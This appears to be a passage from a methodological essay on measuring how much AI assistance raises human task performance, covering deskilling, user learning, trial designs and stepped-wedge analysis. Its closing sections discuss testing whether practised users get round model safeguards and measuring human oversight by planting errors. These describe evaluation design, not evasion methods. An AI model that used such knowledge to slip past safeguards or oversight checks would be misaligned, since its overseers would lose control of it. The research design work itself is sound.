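Deskilling can also raise measured uplift, simply because people get worse at working without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the Polish doctors got the same benefit at first, and their detection rate without AI then fell as it did in the study, measured uplift would grow even if their detection rate with AI stayed the same.

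| Situation | With AI | Without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| When doctors start using AI | 36.5% | 28.4% | 8.1 points |
| Later, with detection using AI unchanged | 36.5% | 22.4% | 14.1 points |
| Later, with detection using AI slightly worse | 33.0% | 22.4% | 10.6 points |

In the second row, patients examined with AI are no better off than before, although uplift has risen by 6 points. In the third row they are worse off, yet uplift is still higher than at the start. This could happen if doctors search less carefully even with AI on and so miss adenomas that the software also misses.

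The higher figures correctly measure how much detection would fall if a clinic's software stopped working tomorrow, which is 14.1 points in the second situation. But they overstate how much AI has raised detection since it arrived. The real increase is 8.1 points in the second situation and only 4.6 in the third.

Randomisation alone does not solve this problem. The Polish clinics were part of a trial that randomly assigned patients to colonoscopy with or without AI, and the same doctors did both. If using AI makes these doctors less careful without it, this carry-over will lead the trial to overestimate how much AI improves on ordinary practice.

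Uplift can also fall because people have learned from AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* cites a 2025 study by Lira and colleagues in which people wrote better without AI after practising with it. If such practice raised writers' average score without AI from 50 to 60 while their score with AI stayed at 70, uplift would fall from 20 points to 10 even though the writers had improved.

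## Study designs and timings that remain valid

Uplift can change because the model improves, because users get better at using it, or because people get worse at working without it. Researchers who run uplift studies say this makes results from different dates hard to compare. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 of these researchers and interviewed 16, in July and August 2025, about studies that ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000. One interviewee pointed out that when reviewers ask for results with a newer model, the team has to recruit new participants, whereas a benchmark can simply be rerun.

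The baseline can drift too. Suppose a developer compares each new model with the one before and acts only on a gain of at least 5 points. Five successive models that each add 3 points would never prompt action, although together they add 15. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem.

The interviewees suggested handling uneven AI proficiency by recruiting only people who are already proficient, training everyone beforehand, randomising within groups of similar experience, or adjusting for skill in the analysis. The first two methods change the estimand, because the results then describe skilled users. The other two can keep the original estimand and make the comparison between arms fairer. For models that change during a study, interviewees wanted developers to guarantee access to a fixed version. These are practitioners' suggestions, which the interviews did not test.

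McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to disclose what training in using AI participants received, how much experience they already had, which models and tools they could use, and which safeguards were in place. Under their STREAM reporting standard, developers should also predict how much better a model might perform three to six months after release, as people find better prompts and tools. For a model with published weights, the prediction should cover 12 to 24 months. A single qualitative statement can meet the minimum requirement for this prediction.

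The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* include measuring participants' AI literacy before randomising them, because a later measurement may already reflect the treatment. In trials with fewer than 500 people, the paper recommends then randomising within groups of similar literacy and expertise. It also advises researchers to check whether learning, task order or a change in the AI affected the result, and to count lost skills and complacency as possible harms. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

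### A short trial of typical users

In the simplest design, researchers recruit from the population they care about, randomly assign AI access, and measure results within hours or days. This estimates the uplift that today's users get from today's model. Such trials are relatively cheap and leave little time for the model to be updated or for people in the control arm to break the rules.

A trial's result suits decisions that take effect soon and can be reversed. An old trial can still be useful as a record of how often people succeeded without AI, which will be harder to measure once nearly everyone uses AI.

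### Training to a set standard

To estimate what practised users can do, researchers can train participants until they reach a set standard. The standard might be getting correct answers from the model on 8 of 10 practice problems in an unrelated field. Once participants pass, the researchers randomly assign them to do the real task with or without AI. This design estimates uplift among people who have reached that standard. Active Site's laboratory trial instead gave everyone a four-hour course, which equalised teaching time but not necessarily skill.

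Suppose 30 of 100 recruits never pass the training. If the researchers exclude them before random assignment, the two arms are still comparable, but the result applies only to the 70 who passed. If the researchers instead assign people first and train only the AI arm, excluding those who fail leaves that arm with its more capable members, and the researchers would mistake their ability for an effect of AI.

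Some less skilled people will also pass a ten-problem test by chance. Someone who succeeds on 60 per cent of problems has a 17 per cent chance of passing on each try, and a 60 per cent chance of passing at least once in five tries, even without improving. The chance of passing two given tests in a row is only 3 per cent, so requiring two consecutive passes is much stricter.

The cost is hard to predict because some people may need several times as much practice as others. Participants who have just become skilled with AI may also dislike being in the control arm, and some may use AI anyway. The training can include only techniques the trainers know, so if users discover a much better one a year after release, the trial will have underestimated what practised users can do.

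### Stratifying by proficiency

Researchers can test participants' proficiency first, sort them into bands and randomly assign AI access within each band. This gives a separate estimate of uplift for each level of proficiency, much as Corrigan and colleagues proposed for surgeons. Unlike in an expertise-based trial, any participant can be assigned to either arm.

Suppose uplift is 5 points for new users and 20 for practised ones. If practised users make up 20 per cent of the population, average uplift is 8 points. If their share later rises to 70 per cent, the average becomes 15.5. A researcher who knows the uplift for each group could update the average by surveying users' proficiency, which would cost much less than another trial.

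The update assumes that the model stays the same and that future practised users will resemble current ones, who may have taken up AI early because it suited their work. The researchers randomised access to AI but not practice, so the 15-point gap between the bands is not necessarily the effect of practice.

Stratifying also requires more people. A trial of 200 typical users would have only about 20 practised users in each arm. Researchers could recruit extra practised users and give each of them less weight in the average.

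### Repeated measurement of the same people

To see how quickly people improve, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly. They give both arms a new task every week or month and record the task order, the dates and any use of AI in between. They can then estimate uplift at each amount of practice, up to the last measurement, but they can't reliably project a plateau from a few early scores.

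Rotating the order of tasks keeps a run of easy tasks from being mistaken for learning. With six tasks, researchers can start one sixth of each arm on each task and have everyone follow the same repeating order. Each task then appears equally often at each stage, so differences in difficulty cancel out in the group average, but they still affect each person's learning curve.

*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the practical difficulties of studying users over time. Frequent check-ins provide more data but burden participants, the software may break or change, and people drop out. Early excitement about a tool can also distort what people think of it, so reported benefits may fall after a month even if the real benefit has not.

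Researchers can guard against survivorship bias by comparing early and late scores for the same people and reporting the early scores of those who dropped out. Keeping the control group off AI for months is harder.

### Fresh cohorts and continuous trials

Researchers can track the whole population by recruiting new people at intervals, say every six months, and giving each cohort the same tasks. This design estimates uplift for typical users at each date. No participant has seen the tasks before, so familiarity with them cannot explain a rise in uplift.

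In a continuous trial, recruitment never stops. The researchers randomly assign each week's participants to no AI, an older model or the current one, and add another arm when a developer releases a new model. They should compare participants only with others who enrolled in the same weeks. Otherwise they could mistake improvements in users' skills since the trial began for an effect of the new model. Keeping a trial running is expensive, but the staff, tasks and equipment are already in place when a new model appears.

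Studies with small cohorts can detect only large changes in uplift. Suppose each cohort has 150 people, half of whom use AI, and success rates are around 30 per cent. The margin of error is about 15 points for one cohort's uplift and about 21 points for the change in uplift between two cohorts. Detecting a change of 5 or 10 points would require much larger cohorts or a long series of cohorts.

The method also depends on finding similar people each time. As more people rely on AI, those willing to work without it become less typical, which is the selection problem METR had with software developers. The tasks may leak into a model's training data. Even without these problems, a rise in uplift between cohorts does not show how much of the increase came from better models and how much from more skilled users.

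### Fixed model versions and a two-by-two comparison

Researchers can separate those two causes if they can still use the old model. Suppose they test new and practised users with both models and find these success rates.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 20% | 35% |
| Practised users | 30% | 50% |

If a first study tested new users with the old model and a second tested practised users with the new one, researchers would see only a rise from 20 to 50 per cent. The full table divides those 30 points into three parts:

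30 = 15 from the model + 10 from practice + 5 from the two together

The new model adds 15 points for new users, and practice adds 10 points with the old model. The last 5 points require both the new model and practice, perhaps because practised users use features that beginners overlook. The new model therefore adds 20 points for practised users, and practice adds 15 points with the new model.

On release day, nobody has had months of practice with the new model. People who have practised with the old one can try it, but their scores measure only how well their existing skills carry over. A researcher who adds the two separate gains to the starting rate would predict 45 per cent for practised users of the new model, which is 5 points too low. If the new model handled vague requests so well that practice hardly helped, practised users might reach only 40 per cent, and the same prediction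 would be 5 points too high.

The combined effect is also hard to measure. With 200 people in each of the four groups and one attempt each, its margin of error is about 13 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 5,200 people in total. Measuring uplift also requires a comparison with people working without AI. If new and practised users both succeeded 10 per cent of the time without AI, uplift would rise from 10 points to 40.

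A fixed version has to include everything that affects the answers, because a developer can change the results by altering the safety filters, hidden instructions or tools while keeping the same underlying model. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers could give researchers secure access to fixed versions without releasing them publicly. The developer pays to keep the old system running, and the main risk is that the study describes a system nobody uses any more.

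### Comparing long-exposed with newly exposed users

The practised users in such a comparison may differ from the new ones in ways other than practice, because they usually chose to practise. Google avoided a similar problem in its research on search advertising by randomly choosing who got the experience. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how changes to the ads affected how willing people were to click on them later. Showing more ads may bring in more money at first, but people learn to ignore ads that aren't useful to them.

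An ordinary test of two versions mixes the immediate effect with this learning. The immediate effect also varies with the season and other updates, often by more than the slow change the researchers were looking for. They therefore showed one randomly chosen group the new version for a long period, typically about three months, and then showed both groups the same version. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen before. (Google identified users by browser cookies, so the groups really consisted of browsers.)

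This method gives no result until the end. To follow learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the new version each day to a different random sample of users who normally saw the old one. They compared each day's sample with the long-exposed group, which saw the same version that day and differed only in its previous experience.

After each of ten changes to Google's ads system, people's willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, at about the same rate each time. After finding strong long-term effects on smartphones, Google roughly halved the number of ads in its mobile search over two years.

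Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) say in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the method can measure user learning outside advertising. That seems plausible for AI, though willingness to click is a habit rather than a skill, and few AI studies could have as many users as Google's. The curves are also averages, so they do not show how any one person learned.

An employer with 1,000 staff could give an AI assistant to 500 chosen at random in January. Each month, it could give another 50 people their first access and compare them with the January group on the same tasks with the same model. The difference would estimate the effect of practice, not uplift, because everyone in the comparison has AI. To find out whether months of AI use had changed unaided skills, the employer could have both groups do some tasks without AI, testing the newcomers before they get access.

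A person who has used the assistant for a month is no longer a newcomer, so the employer would run out of newcomers after ten months. Some staff would probably use a chatbot at home while they waited, which would make the effect of practice look smaller than it is. With only 50 newcomers a month, the employer would also need to combine several months' results to detect a modest difference.

### Staggered rollouts

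A company that plans to give everyone AI can run a stepped-wedge trial, in which it randomly chooses when each team gets access. According to *The batched stepped wedge design*, this design suits changes that an organisation cannot undo, and it may need fewer participants than a standard trial that randomises whole groups. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that it need not cost much, because companies often introduce products in stages anyway. But if managers choose which teams go first, they may pick the most enthusiastic ones.

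In a stepped wedge trial, the estimand can be uplift after each length of exposure, but the traditional analysis assumes that a treatment has its full effect immediately. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2022) showed that this analysis can make a beneficial treatment look harmful when the effect changes with exposure.

Suppose that every team would succeed at 40 per cent of its tasks without AI, and that AI adds 2 percentage points in a team's first month of use, 8 in its second and 20 in its third.

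| Team | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, gets AI in month 2 | 40% | 42% | 48% | 60% |
| B, gets AI in month 3 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 48% |
| C, gets AI in month 4 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 42% |

AI helps every team in every month of use, and the average of the three effects is 10 points. A standard regression allows for differences between teams and between months but assumes a constant effect of AI. For this table, its estimate is

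1.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.8 points

The three weights add up to 1, but the effect in the third month of use has a negative weight. In month 4, team C starts using AI and gains 2 points, while team A gains 12 because its members are getting better at using it. The regression treats part of team A's gain as an improvement that every team would have made that month anyway. Team C gained much less than that, so AI appears to have reduced its gain.

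The solution is to estimate a separate effect for each month of exposure, then report either the average of these effects or the effect after the longest exposure. In this example, the method recovers the true effects of 2, 8 and 20 points. With real data, its margins of error would be wider than those of the simpler analysis. *Sample Size Calculations for Stepped Wedge Designs with Treatment Effects* reports that the choice between the average and the longest-exposure effect can strongly influence the chance of detecting an effect, so the choice also matters when planning the trial.

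A model update during the rollout complicates this solution. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, distinguish effects that depend on how long a group has had the treatment from effects that depend on the date. Users' learning is the first kind and a model update is the second. Lee and colleagues found that an analysis designed for one kind can give a result with the wrong sign when the other is present. They did not study trials with both kinds, which an AI rollout would often have.

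If a better model arrived in month 4 of the example, when every team already had AI, the analysis could not separate the new model's benefit from other changes that affected everyone that month. The company could avoid this by using a fixed version throughout, or by keeping some teams without AI until after the update. If it deliberately introduced one model and then another, it would be testing two treatments. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2026) extends the warning about assuming constant effects to such trials.

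### Matching the study to the decision

How far ahead a study needs to look depends partly on whether the developer can reverse the decision to release the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can test trained users before release, study more practised users afterwards and tighten the safeguards if uplift is larger than expected. A developer that publishes weights can't tighten the safeguards later, so it should allow a larger margin for what users may still learn.

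Users can also learn to get round safeguards, so testing safeguards requires a different comparison. Researchers could randomly assign practised users to the same model with its safeguards on or off, let them make repeated attempts, and include a group without AI. The relevant measure is the uplift over the group without AI that remains when the safeguards are on. Testing only first attempts could overstate how well the safeguards work against someone who keeps trying.

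For workplace adoption, a staggered rollout can measure the average effect over the whole period of use, for the company's own staff and work.

Researchers can measure human oversight by planting known errors among an AI system's normal outputs and counting how many the supervisors catch. About 100 planted errors would give a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, or somewhat more if a few supervisors saw most of them. The errors should be rare, because supervisors who keep finding them may become more alert. The researchers also need to stop any missed error from causing harm.

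Measuring how well the latest model performs a study's tasks alone and how proficient current users are can help show when to repeat the study, and is cheaper than repeating it. Repeating every study on a fixed schedule would waste money when little had changed and could miss a sudden improvement in between. A developer might decide to repeat a study if the model's score rises by 10 points or the share of practised users doubles. These numbers are arbitrary, but setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient change.

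| Decision | Estimand | Design | Timing | Repeat when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model on the developer's own servers | Uplift for new and for trained users | Short trial, stratified by proficiency, with some participants trained to a standard | Before release, with a longer study afterwards | A new model does much better alone on the study's tasks, or users become much more proficient |
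| Publish a model's weights | Uplift for practised, persistent users over the following years | Training to a standard, then repeated attempts with expert help in using the model | Before publication, with a forecast for 12 to 24 months | Better tools or techniques appear before publication; afterwards, a new study can inform only later releases |
| Set or relax safeguards | Uplift that remains for practised users with safeguards on | Continuous trial with safeguards on, safeguards off and no AI | Before the change, then at regular intervals | The model or its filters change, or users find a new way round them |
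| Adopt AI in a workplace | Average effect on the organisation's own work over the period of use, including learning | Staggered rollout with a fixed model version and a separate effect for each month of exposure | From first access until most staff have nearly stopped improving | The model, the work or much of the workforce changes |
| Rely on human oversight | Share of serious AI errors that practised supervisors catch | Planted errors, with long-exposed and newly exposed supervisors compared, and some tasks without AI | After months of routine use, and again just after each update | The model or the approval settings change, or the catch rate falls below a set minimum |
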